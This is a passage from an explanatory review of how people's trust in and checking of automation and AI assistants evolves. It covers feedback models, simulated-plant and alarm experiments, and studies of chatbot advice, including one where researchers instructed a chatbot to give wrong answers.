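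The threshold also produces all-or-nothing reliance. Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurising plant in four-minute trials. These people spent nearly all or none of each trial in automatic control. With no threshold, the simulated operators kept switching between automatic and manual control, and the model explained only 6 percent of the variation in the data. With a threshold of 0.7, they never changed their first choice, and the model explained 4 percent. With a threshold of 0.27, the model explained between 74 and 79 percent, depending on the condition.

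The model fits the data well, but Gao and Lee chose some of its parameter values by searching for a good fit to the same data. The experiment also couldn't test the no-use loop, because every trial began in automatic control and the operators could therefore see how well it was working. The model also doesn't include checking. An operator who trusts the automation only slightly more than herself can still hand over the whole plant, because she has no option to use it and verify some of its work.

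Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted a similar threshold model separately to each of 16 people in a driving simulator. For 13 of them, the model reproduced whether the driver was using the automation with more than 80 percent accuracy. For seven drivers whose data the model fitted well, they also estimated it from the first half of the drive and used it to predict the second half. Accuracy was above 80 percent for four of the seven. They assumed that a driver's trust changes in the same way whether or not the automation is on, so their results can't show whether using the automation affects trust.

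### Agents who can accept, verify or work alone

Biswas's simulation, the source of the earlier 0.15 example of overreliance, includes checking. At each step, 400 simulated users face a task and either solve it alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They weigh each option's effort against its expected result and usually choose the best option.

Each user keeps a tally of right, partly right and wrong answers. Verified answers are recorded accurately, while unverified answers count for less but may be recorded as better than they were. This is the no-checking loop, which is weak by itself in this model. Users' trust in a poor AI ended at 0.534 without the evidence from verification and 0.497 with it. Users who learned from each other's experience but had no incentive to copy each other's behaviour still verified 29 percent of the time at the end of the run.

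In Biswas's model, checking collapses when users copy each other. Users get a bonus for accepting an answer unchecked, and the bonus grows with the share of their neighbours who did so in the previous step. At its highest setting, the bonus reaches 0.6 when all of a user's neighbours skipped checking, compared with 1 for a right answer. In the main comparison, adding the bonus cut the verification rate from 0.292 to 0.004 and raised overreliance, scored as in the earlier example, from 0.303 to 0.513.

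As Biswas strengthened the social feedback, verification fell smoothly. At every strength, users who started with low trust ended up at the same level as those who started with high trust. The simulation therefore showed no hysteresis, which is when a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Gao and Lee's model does show hysteresis, because an operator who trusts the automation exactly as much as she trusts herself stays in her current mode.

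Biswas also analyses a simplified version in which everyone is alike and chooses between careful and unchecked use. This version can have hysteresis. Suppose people choose as decisively as in the simulation, the social bonus is at its highest setting, and careful use is worth 0.3 more than unchecked use before the bonus is added. The share of people who skip checking then has two stable levels, 7 percent and 93 percent, with a tipping point at 50 percent. A starting share of 45 percent falls to 7 percent, while one of 55 percent rises to 93 percent.

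Suppose checking slowly becomes more tedious, so the advantage of careful use shrinks. The share of people who skip checking rises gradually from 7 percent to 21 percent, while the tipping point falls toward it. When the advantage reaches about 0.26, the stable equilibrium and the unstable one at the tipping point merge and disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation. With no equilibrium left nearby, the share jumps to about 96 percent. Raising the advantage back to 0.3 doesn't undo the jump, because it has to exceed about 0.34 before most people check again.

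Such a jump is possible only if social influence is strong enough compared with the randomness in people's choices. It was strong enough at the top of the simulation's range, but the simulated users differed in skill and trust, so they stopped checking at different points and checking declined gradually instead of suddenly. Biswas therefore expects real checking to decline gradually too, which would make the loss harder to notice.

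Making checks easier raised verification much less than letting users see who else had verified. With social feedback at half its highest strength, users verified 4 percent of the time. Reducing the effort of checking to a quarter raised this to 12 percent, while showing users who else had verified raised it to 100 percent at a strong setting. The checking rule, which leaves out what colleagues do, implies that such a large reduction in effort should matter a great deal. Biswas did not estimate the model from human data, so the directions of these effects are more informative than their sizes.

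### Starting attitudes and lock-in

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that people's first attitudes to AI determine how they end up using it. Hila distinguishes five strategies, from using an AI's answers only as prompts for one's own reasoning to accepting them by default. People move between these strategies as their trust changes, as they notice errors and as checking takes effort. Hila describes three likely paths.

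People who begin with high trust and want to produce as much as possible tend to get stuck accepting outputs by default. They take fluent, confident answers as a sign of quality, so they find errors late and do little about them. They may start checking a few outputs, but they often stop because accepting everything is easier.

People who begin with low trust and want reliable results first check everything against other sources. Because this is a burden, they settle into checking mainly where the stakes are high. People who mainly want to understand a subject begin by questioning the answers closely. They delegate more as their trust rises and pull back when they notice errors, so they also end up with lasting partial trust.

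If Hila is right, the bookkeeper's best protection is to start out suspicious. But the paper contains no simulation or human data and no rule for how people move between strategies, so the three paths are plausible stories and not results derived from the model. They also combine two explanations. The productive user may skip checks because she trusted the assistant early and so missed its errors, or because she has always cared more about speed. In the second case, she would have ended up skipping checks even after a bad first week with the assistant.

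Hila adds a prisoner's dilemma among people in the same trade. Each person gains by accepting AI output unchecked, whatever the others do, yet everyone would be better off if all of them checked. When most people skip checks, those who check produce less and fall behind, so even careful people stop checking. Hila thinks a minority of careful users could persist, and that institutions could change the incentives with audits and penalties. Showing people that their colleagues check might help much less here than in Biswas's model, where users stop checking because they copy their peers rather than because they have to compete with them.

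### Loops that run through skill

Reliance can also reinforce itself by making people worse at doing the work themselves. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner whose skill grows when she practises and decays when she delegates. She delegates more whenever the AI's results are better than her own. In the model, two outcomes are stable, high skill with no delegation and low skill with full delegation.

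In Huang and Vishnoi's model with default settings, the AI's skill is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the learner commits to delegating exactly a third of her tasks, her skill settles at 0.5 and returns there after any disturbance, because she doesn't adjust how much she delegates. If she lets her delegation follow recent results, the same combination of skill and delegation is still an equilibrium, but an unstable one. A slightly bad week makes her delegate more, so she practises less and slides towards full delegation.

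Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, study a whole population and add an opposing force by making AI-assisted work less valuable as more people produce similar things. If the loss of skill matters more than this crowding, the population has hysteresis. In their example, most people adopt AI once its benefit rises above 0.925 and give it up only if the benefit falls below 0.325. If crowding matters more, the population settles into a stable mix of AI use and unaided work, but this doesn't imply that any individual partially trusts AI.

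### What would decide between the models

The models differ on whether a middle level of trust can last, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what people learn and how they respond. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), included in the table, uses game theory to model a strategy like the one in *Trust or Check?*, in which people check constantly at first and only occasionally after a run of good results. This strategy does better than constant checking when checks are burdensome enough.

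| Model | What feeds back | Does a middle level last? | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Lee | Using automation reveals how good it is | Trust can stay in the middle, but reliance switches completely | 24 plant operators |
| Biswas | Unchecked answers raise trust, and users copy peers who skip checks | Some checking lasts, unless social influence is strong | None |
| Hila | Trust, noticed errors and effort change people's strategy | Yes for cautious or curious users, no for those who want output | None |
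| Huang and Vishnoi | Delegation lowers skill, which invites more delegation | Only if the user fixes the share she delegates | None |
| Frigerio and colleagues | Lost skill encourages AI use, and crowding discourages it | A mixed population lasts if crowding is the stronger force | None |
| *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* | The partner's behaviour decides when checking can ease off | Yes, because the strategy fixes the later checking rate | None |

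A middle level of trust tends to last when people keep some part of their behaviour fixed, and to fail when all of it responds to recent impressions. The fixed part is the extra 5 percent of random checks for the bookkeeper, the commitment to delegate a third of her tasks for the learner, and the checking probability for the game player.

The fitted models describe people switching automation on and off, so nobody has yet fitted any of these models to data on how often people check. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026; a different Biswas) provides some evidence on beliefs. It reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people made 7,200 decisions with AI advice and after each one estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3 percent of cases the estimate didn't change. People were more likely to change it when the outcome was far from what they expected,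 so a confident user would react more often to an error than to another right answer. That would slow an upward spiral of trust as long as users see the errors. But the participants learned after every decision whether the AI had been right, and the no-checking loop starts when people stop finding that out.

An experiment could test the loop by telling people whether an answer was right only if they check it. The experimenter would need to measure how much people's estimate of the error rate falls when they check less, and how much their checking falls when that estimate falls. The product of these two responses determines whether a disturbance grows or shrinks. The bookkeeper who went by her impressions noticed 0.04 percentage points fewer errors for each point she cut from her checking, and she cut her checking by 20 points for each point fewer errors she noticed. The product is 0.8, so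 a disturbance shrinks by a fifth each month. If the product were above 1, a small change in her checking would grow until she checked everything or nothing.

To test whether early experience matters apart from personality, the experimenter could randomly assign half the participants to see several errors in the first week and the other half to see none, then give everyone the same system. If the two groups' checking converges, the early errors had only a temporary effect. If it stays apart, there is more than one stable level. To test for hysteresis, the experimenter could slowly raise the error rate and then lower it again. If people check more at a 5 percent error rate on the way down than they did on the way up, even after several weeks at that rate, their checking depends on more than the current error rate.

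## Laboratory experiments with automated machinery

Benk and Sokol trace the idea of calibrated trust to research on workplace automation, which aimed to help operators decide when to rely on their tools. Psychologists and engineers put volunteers in charge of simulated plants, cockpits and drones, chose how often the automation failed, and recorded what the volunteers did. These experiments test some of the feedback models' assumptions, such as that people check less when they trust more.

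### Trust in a simulated plant

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave the work to the plant's three automatic controllers or take over by hand. Lee and Moray published the research in papers in 1992 and 1994. Lee's 1992 doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments with the plant.

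Operators' trust grew as they worked with the plant, fell when a fault occurred and then recovered. Even a brief fault affected trust for several trials. A stable level of trust should recover like this after a disturbance.

Operators tended to run the plant under automatic control when they trusted it more than their own manual skill, and to take over when they didn't. In Lee's time-series model, which takes account of earlier trials as well as the current one, trust, self-confidence and a fixed bias for each operator explained 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in the use of the controllers. The model also worked when the faults were different, and the biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. Gao and Lee later included the difference between trust and self-confidence in their model of how operators switch between automatic and manual control.

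Because reliance depends on this gap, it can change while trust stays the same. Suppose the bookkeeper rates her trust in the assistant at 0.6 and her confidence in her own sorting at 0.5, so she lets it sort the expenses. After a course in bookkeeping, her confidence rises to 0.7 and she goes back to sorting them herself. Judging by her use alone, she would seem to have lost trust in the assistant, but her trust is still 0.6.

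Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. The no-checking loop depends on this link between trust and checking, but the finding doesn't establish which one causes the other. An operator who checks more often may also see more faults and so lose trust.

Later work suggests that the gap matters most when people have to switch the automation on. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, a dissertation, contrasts such systems with automation that is always present, where accuracy and task difficulty both affect how much people depend on it. When people choose whether to switch the automation on, a small body of research suggests that trust combined with self-confidence affects their dependence, but accuracy and task difficulty do not. Accounting software that suggests a category for every expense is always present,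 whereas the bookkeeper has to decide to open a chat assistant.

Another result from the plant research has held up less well. Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that operators' trust rests first on faith (a belief that the machine will handle whatever situations arise), then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the study with undergraduates and found that dependability was the best predictor of overall trust. Their participants also used automatic control more than those in the original study. Reliance levels measured in the 1990s may therefore not reflect how much people rely on machines now, even if trust still falls and recovers in the same way.

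### Failures that people miss when automation is steady

Lee's operators had a reason to watch the plant because they could see it go wrong. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how watchful people remain when they have other work to do. Over four 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation, forty people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

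For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine was constant were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency.

People seem to have watched the automation less partly because its reliability stayed constant. High reliability can't be the whole explanation, because the constant condition included automation that was steadily poor. Once people have learned how a machine behaves, they may feel that watching it will teach them little more, whereas a machine that keeps changing gives them a reason to look again.

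Competing work also affected whether participants noticed failures. They detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether reliability was constant or variable, but missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

A long run of steady performance is therefore a risk for the bookkeeper even if she estimates the error rate correctly. She may know that the assistant gets 5 percent of expenses wrong and still read the batches less carefully in the week before a tax deadline. She might not notice the change, because she still opens the same number of batches.

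A low detection rate doesn't by itself prove that people monitored the automation too little, because they had other tasks that also needed attention. A pilot who stares at one gauge will neglect the steering. But the constant and variable groups had the same competing tasks, so those tasks can't explain the difference in their detection rates.

### Matching and all-or-nothing responses

An alarm that is often false gives people a simpler choice between responding to it and ignoring it. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students responded at roughly the rate at which they expected alarms to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10 percent or so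 took an all-or-none approach.

Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms reduces accuracy, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. Suppose 75 of 100 alarms are true and a student can't tell which. If he responds to all of them, he is right 75 times. If he responds to 75 at random, he correctly answers about 56 true alarms and correctly ignores about 6 false ones, so he is right 62 or 63 times. If only 25 of the alarms are true, he is again right 62 or 63 times by matching, but he would be right 75 times if he ignored them all.

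Unequal stakes change whether it is better to respond to every alarm or to none, but they don't make matching better than both. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true, and ignoring a true alarm loses 10 units while responding to a false one loses 1. Responding to every alarm loses 75 units. Matching, which here means responding to a random 25, leads to about 19 needless responses and 19 ignored true alarms, for a loss of about 206. Ignoring every alarm loses 250. The average loss changes linearly with the response rate, so it is always lowest at one of the two extremes. The all-or-none rule for checking identical items holds for the same reason.

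These figures assume that people choose at random which alarms to respond to. A student who could recognise the true alarms, and responded only to those, would respond to 75 percent of all alarms and be right every time. A response rate that equals the alarm's reliability therefore does not by itself show that someone is making a mistake.

People also match when random choice costs them money. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that they do so even when the outcomes have no pattern. When someone described the strategy of always choosing the likelier option, many of these people rated it as better. Matching seems to be an intuitive response that people can override with thought but often don't. Someone who agrees that another strategy is better but keeps matching has a stable habit that conflicts with her own judgment.

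Matching can last partly because the frequency it follows changes slowly. If 75 of the last 100 alarms were true, one more false alarm lowers the share of true alarms only to 74.3 percent, so the person has little reason to change her response rate. She also can't learn from any single outcome that she would do better by responding to every alarm.

The bookkeeper's habit of checking one batch in five differs from matching, although both fall between full reliance and none. Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. A user who matches accepts 80 answers and reverses 20 at random, which leaves her with 68 right. A user who checks 20 at random, catches 80 percent of the errors among them and corrects those ends up with about 83 right. Matching does worse because it reverses right answers along with wrong ones, whereas a check can distinguish between them.

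Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how being able to check alarms affects people's responses to them. Across four experiments with 256 participants, between 10 and 90 percent of the alarms were true. When participants could not check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most participants left many alarms unanswered, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The effect was much smaller when participants could check an alarm against other data. Making the checks more laborious did not change this result, but giving participants a second task at the same time did.

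Individuals may drift towards the extremes of trust even when they can check the automation. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students steer a marker on a screen while an automated aid looked for people in photographs from a drone. Participants could switch to the photographs to check the aid, but they couldn't steer while they looked. Each participant completed 100 ten-second trials, and 70 percent of the aid's alarms were correct. The table gives the share of alarms that participants followed without checking.

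| Trials | Average share followed unchecked | People above 90% | People below 10% | People in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 29% | 4 | 19 | 18 |
| 26–50 | 42% | 8 | 16 | 17 |
| 51–75 | 53% | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| 76–100 | 54% | 16 | 15 | 10 |

By the end, only 10 of the 41 people were between the extremes, although the average had moved towards the aid's 70 percent accuracy, as if the group were learning to match it. Behaviour when the aid was silent changed in a similar way. Silence was right 84 percent of the time, and the number of people who almost always relied on it without checking rose from 8 to 20.

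Schuler and Yang describe the people below 10 percent as disusing the aid. But the measure counts only alarms that people followed without checking, so some of this group may instead have checked almost every alarm and then acted on it. That would be an extreme level of checking, but not a rejection of the aid. Either way, the results weaken the case that matching lasts. Most of Bliss and colleagues' students matched over two blocks of trials, but most of Schuler and Yang's participants had left the middle range within about half an hour.

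### Three patterns of trust

In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) later used almost the same task to track people's feelings of trust as well as their behavior. The 130 participants used a threat detector that was right on 62 to 70 percent of trials. After each of 100 trials, they learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it on a scale from 0 to 1.

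Chung and Yang compared these ratings with a simple formula:

expected trust = (a + s × successes) / (a + s × successes + b + f × failures)

Here a and b stand for the good and bad experience of automation that a person starts with, and s and f for how much each new success and failure counts. The researchers fitted these four numbers to each participant, then found three groups when they sorted participants by average trust and by how far their ratings differed from the formula's predictions.

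| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 (70%) | 25 (19%) | 14 (11%) |
| Typical gap between rating and formula | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Trials on which they checked the photographs | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Trials on which they followed the detector unchecked | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Average total score, out of 1,500 | 1,082 | 963 | 1,087 |

The Bayesian decision makers changed their trust gradually as evidence came in. On average, their starting numbers were a = 232 and b = 128, with s = 2.2 and f = 1.9. Someone with exactly these numbers would begin with a trust of 0.64. Because they would have so much prior experience to draw on, a failure on the first trial would lower their trust by only 0.003. After 66 successes and 34 failures, it would be 0.66.

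Disbelievers had low trust throughout. With their average numbers, a failure counted about fifteen times as much as a success, and trust would fall from 0.18 to 0.15 over the same 100 trials. They checked the photographs most often, which left less time for steering. They did not score significantly better at finding threats, partly because slower reports earned fewer points, and their total scores were lower than the Bayesian group's. Their trust was stable but too low for this task.

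Oscillators' trust swung sharply up and down, and the formula predicted it poorly. But they followed and checked the detector about as often as the Bayesian group did, and scored about as well. Large swings in trust don't necessarily lead to different overall performance.

The Bayesian pattern comes closest to stable partial trust. Seven in ten people had it, and earlier experiments with aids that were 70 to 90 percent reliable found the same three patterns. But Chung and Yang sorted people by their ratings, not by how often they checked. The Bayesian group's checking rates averaged 51 percent, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. An even spread from 0 to 100 percent would have a standard deviation of 29 points, so many of them must have checked almost always or almost never. Moderate trust in a detector can occur with all-or-nothing checking, as it did with all-or-nothing control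 in Gao and Lee's model.

Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of automation, while oscillators scored higher on extraversion and positive mood. Chung and Yang used seven such traits to predict people's groups with 70 percent accuracy. Labeling everyone Bayesian would have been just as accurate, since 70 percent of them were. Their method did identify most of the disbelievers and all the oscillators in the test sample, but that sample was a fifth of the participants, so it can have included only a few oscillators.

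### When reliability rises or falls

In all of Chung and Yang's conditions, the detector's reliability stayed the same. AI assistants change with each new version, so a user's trust should change too. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested whether trust changes with reliability. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange, with advice from an automated aid. The colors were split 51 to 49. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose in six steps from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for another.

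In the group whose aid got worse, trust started high and declined after a delay. Trust also declined in the group whose aid got better, even though the participants' answers became more accurate as the advice improved. They were apparently using the aid's advice while trusting it less and less.

Rittenberg and colleagues then tested a group whose aid started at 70 percent reliable and improved to 100 percent. This time trust rose with reliability and levelled off once the aid was perfect. They concluded that trust is hard to restore after people have used an unreliable system, and that people should start using automation only when it is reliable enough.

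The 70 percent group took part in a separate experiment, which weakens the comparison because participants were not randomly assigned to start at 50 or 70 percent. In the opening block, the 70 percent group also trusted its aid less than the other group trusted an aid that was no better than chance. So if a bad start does lasting harm, low initial trust alone doesn't explain it.

No one told the participants which answers were right, so they could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with them. Suppose someone is right on 75 percent of images without the aid. An aid that is right half the time will agree with her on 50 percent of them. A perfect aid will agree with her on 75 percent, so it will seem to her to be wrong a quarter of the time.

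Feedback did not solve this problem. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the rising and falling conditions with 80 people, who learned the right answer after every trial. People who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than those who started with a useless one, and neither group's trust changed noticeably as reliability did. By the end, the group that started with the useless aid had a perfect one, but trusted it less than the other group trusted an aid that was right half the time.

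A further version of the experiment gave a different result. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 participants answer before seeing the advice and then choose whether to change their answer, with no feedback. Trust stayed flat and was about the same in both groups, so a bad start did not visibly reduce it. But when participants disagreed with the aid, they adopted its answer slightly more often as it got better (about 2 percentage points per block) and slightly less often as it got worse (about 3 points per block). Neither trend was statistically clear by itself, but the difference between them was.

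People could produce this result without learning anything about the aid. Suppose a participant switches to the aid's answer whenever it disagrees with hers and she feels unsure. When the aid is poor, many disagreements are its mistakes, and she often feels sure of her answer. When it is perfect, every disagreement is her mistake, and she is more likely to feel unsure. So she switches more often with the perfect aid, although her rule and her trust have not changed. The rule works well as long as she tends to feel unsure when she is wrong.

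People can tell a good aid from a poor one when each person uses only one of them. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, average trust was 3.14 among users of a more reliable aid and 2.30 among users of a less reliable one. People seem to have trouble revising an opinion once they have formed it. If their trust stays the same while a machine goes from useless to perfect, it is stable only in the way a rigid habit is. A bookkeeper who tried an early, poor version of her assistant should therefore test the new one rather than wait for her opinion of it to change.

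### From simulated plants to AI assistants

The strength of these experiments is control. Holland and Neyedli knew exactly how reliable the aid was in every block and randomly assigned people to a sequence of rising or falling reliability, so they could attribute the difference in trust to the sequence. Researchers can't do this with ordinary users, who choose their own assistants, give them a changing mix of work and rarely know their error rates.

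But the experiments were short. Chung and Yang's participants finished their trials in about 30 minutes, and Parasuraman and colleagues' four sessions lasted two hours in total. A person whose trust is steady for half an hour may still stop checking within a year. People can also keep up a tedious routine for an afternoon when they are paid for performance, as Chung and Yang's participants were.

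The machines also failed far more often than a good assistant does. A detector that is 66 percent reliable makes 34 errors in 100 trials. If the bookkeeper's assistant gets 2 percent of expenses wrong, the bookkeeper has a 13 percent chance of seeing no errors in 100 items, even if she checks every one perfectly. These experiments provide little evidence about how people behave after seeing so many items without an error.

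Chung and Yang's participants learned whether the detector had been right even when they hadn't looked at the photographs, so they could not fall into the no-checking loop, which is another difficulty she faces.

The answers in these tasks were also simple to check, because a person was either in one of the four photographs or not. But a letter to a late payer can have the wrong sum, the wrong tone or a misleading account of the law, and she may catch one of these errors and miss the others.

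Despite these differences, researchers have used the same basic design to study AI. According to Benk and Sokol, a typical study varies how trustworthy an AI tool is and measures how much people rely on it, often by counting how many of its predictions they follow. Researchers have used that count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. In the experiment by Holland and colleagues, a researcher using such a count would have concluded that people were slowly gaining trust in the improving aid, even though their own ratings of trust had not changed.

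## Experiments with AI advice and chatbots

A chatbot answers in fluent sentences, usually with reasons, whereas an alarm only sounds or stays silent. Someone who wants to trust a chatbot partially can move her view part of the way toward its answer, check the answer, or withhold judgment until she knows more. Most recent experiments gave participants little chance to check, so they are better evidence of how much weight people give an AI's answers than of how often people would verify them.

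### Declining to answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people still admit ignorance when they can ask an AI. The 3,132 participants were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, and the researchers had picked questions that it nearly always got wrong.

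In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36 percent of the questions and people with it declined 6 percent. In the second, which replaced the live model with recordings of its wrong answers, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The other three experiments added financial incentives for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

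| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants also rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| A reminder of the stakes came with every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| The AI's answer appeared without a request | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
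| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, access to the AI cut the overall share of right answers from 27.5 to 9.2 percent. Some people must therefore have given up right answers they would have reached by themselves. Yet average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

Payment reversed only part of this. When a reminder came with every question, paid participants consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. The accuracy gap between people with and without the AI shrank from 17 points to 11. But paid participants with the AI declined only 8 percent of questions, compared with 41 percent for those without it.

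In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with the AI got 17 percent of questions right, declined 2 percent and got the other 81 percent wrong. They therefore lost an average of 38 cents over six questions, though they would have lost nothing by declining every question. Participants without the AI lost about 8 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues gave participants wrong advice so that nobody could explain the fall in "I don't know" answers as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know the tool was unreliable. Under these payments, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50 percent. Someone who assumed that the AI was right about films 80 percent of the time would expect to gain 6 cents by repeating its answer. She would be overestimating the AI's accuracy on obscure details, and she might have followed it just as readily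 after thinking carefully about the payments.

The fall in accuracy is also not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use, because of the choice of questions. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5 and two other leading models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the rest. If people had used a model that was usually right, those who stopped saying "I don't know" would have given more correct answers. Whether people would stop saying it to the same extent with such a model is untested.

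Hard questions can distort results in another way. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants agreed with 78 percent of a model's wrong answers and 67 percent of its right ones when it gave no explanation or sources. The researchers attributed this to having chosen questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot study. On such questions, the wrong answer often looks more plausible.

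### Following right and wrong answers

People can't check a film detail without the film or another source. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems that people can check with a little arithmetic. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

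In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven such problems, and most of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen problems and the tempting wrong answer to others. It briefly explained its answer in both cases.

In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. People with no chatbot solved 46 percent of the problems. People with access to it solved 71 percent of the problems it got right and 32 percent of those it got wrong, and were about 12 points more confident overall.

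Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they infer the lack of scrutiny from the outcome, so someone who worked through a problem and made the same tempting mistake as the chatbot would count as having surrendered. This probably happened quite often, because people got more than half of the problems wrong without help. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer, participants adopted it about 42 percent of the time (0.53 × 0.80), but their accuracy on these problems was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people with no chatbot.

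The chatbot was right about half the time, so access to it helped slightly overall. People who could use it solved about 51 percent of the problems, compared with 46 percent for people who couldn't. The harm was that users had misplaced confidence and failed to tell the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones.

In the third experiment, pay and feedback together made people better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right answers (92 percent compared with 88). This is a good form of partial trust, since they became more selective without becoming more suspicious in general, although they still followed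 most of the wrong answers.

People who did well on a short intelligence test or enjoyed thinking hard were more likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one. People who said they trusted AI more were less likely to do so.

Other participants avoided the chatbot's errors by hardly using it. In the second experiment, which gave some people only 30 seconds per problem, 170 of the 485 participants consulted it once or never. Participants overall consulted it on an average of 52 percent of the problems where it was available, so the other 315 must have averaged between 71 and 80 percent. The moderate overall average again combines two groups, one that hardly used the chatbot and one that used it on most problems, though not all.

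On some tasks, people trust AI advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how cadets at the US military academy and members of the general public used an AI system's advice on decisions. In each group, people rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. So people don't automatically defer to AI, and results from film trivia or puzzles may not carry over to other tasks.

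Following most of the wrong answers in one session doesn't show drift or establish the lasting disposition that Nguyen calls trust. The participants also had fewer ways to protect themselves than someone using AI at work. Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside aids, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked up an answer. A bookkeeper who doubts an expense category can check the receipt, and she has to deal with any errors in the accounts later.

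### Trust during a writing session

In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) tracked 302 people's trust in a language model while they spent up to 30 minutes writing an essay with it. Before each new request to the model, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to support them. They also rated their self-efficacy, which here means their confidence that they could finish the essay alone.

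Trust rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn, and self-efficacy fell by 0.115. The gap between them therefore shifted toward trust by about 0.23 points per turn, or roughly one point over an average session of 4.7 turns. In Lee's experiments with the pasteurisation plant, a similar gap predicted when operators would hand over control. Consistent with this, writers whose self-efficacy fell by at least two points used more of the model's wording and ideas in their essays than writers whose self-efficacy stayed level.

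Park and colleagues classed 76.5 percent of the writers as having stable trust, meaning that their final rating was within one point of their first and no rating in between was two or more points away from the first. Trust rose by at least two points for 47 people (15.6 percent) and fell by that much for only three. The ratings of the remaining 7 percent moved by two points or more and then came back.

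A minority can produce most of an average rise. A rise of 0.111 points per turn would add up to about 0.5 points over an average session. Suppose the 47 people each gained three points, the three people whose trust fell each lost two, and the other 252 ended where they began. The average rise would then be (47 × 3 − 3 × 2) / 302, or 0.45 points.

Many small changes could also produce the same average. If half of the writers went from 5 to 6 and the other half stayed at 5, the average would rise by half a point and every writer would count as stable. Both probably happened. The stable group's average was 5.96 at the start and 6.25 during the session, so its trust seems to have risen slightly too.

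The scale also makes trust look stable. Someone who begins at 6 or 7 can't gain two points on a scale that ends at 7. Nobody in the group with rising trust began above 5, and their average starting point was 4. A writer whose trust was already near the maximum might have become less critical of the model without changing her rating.

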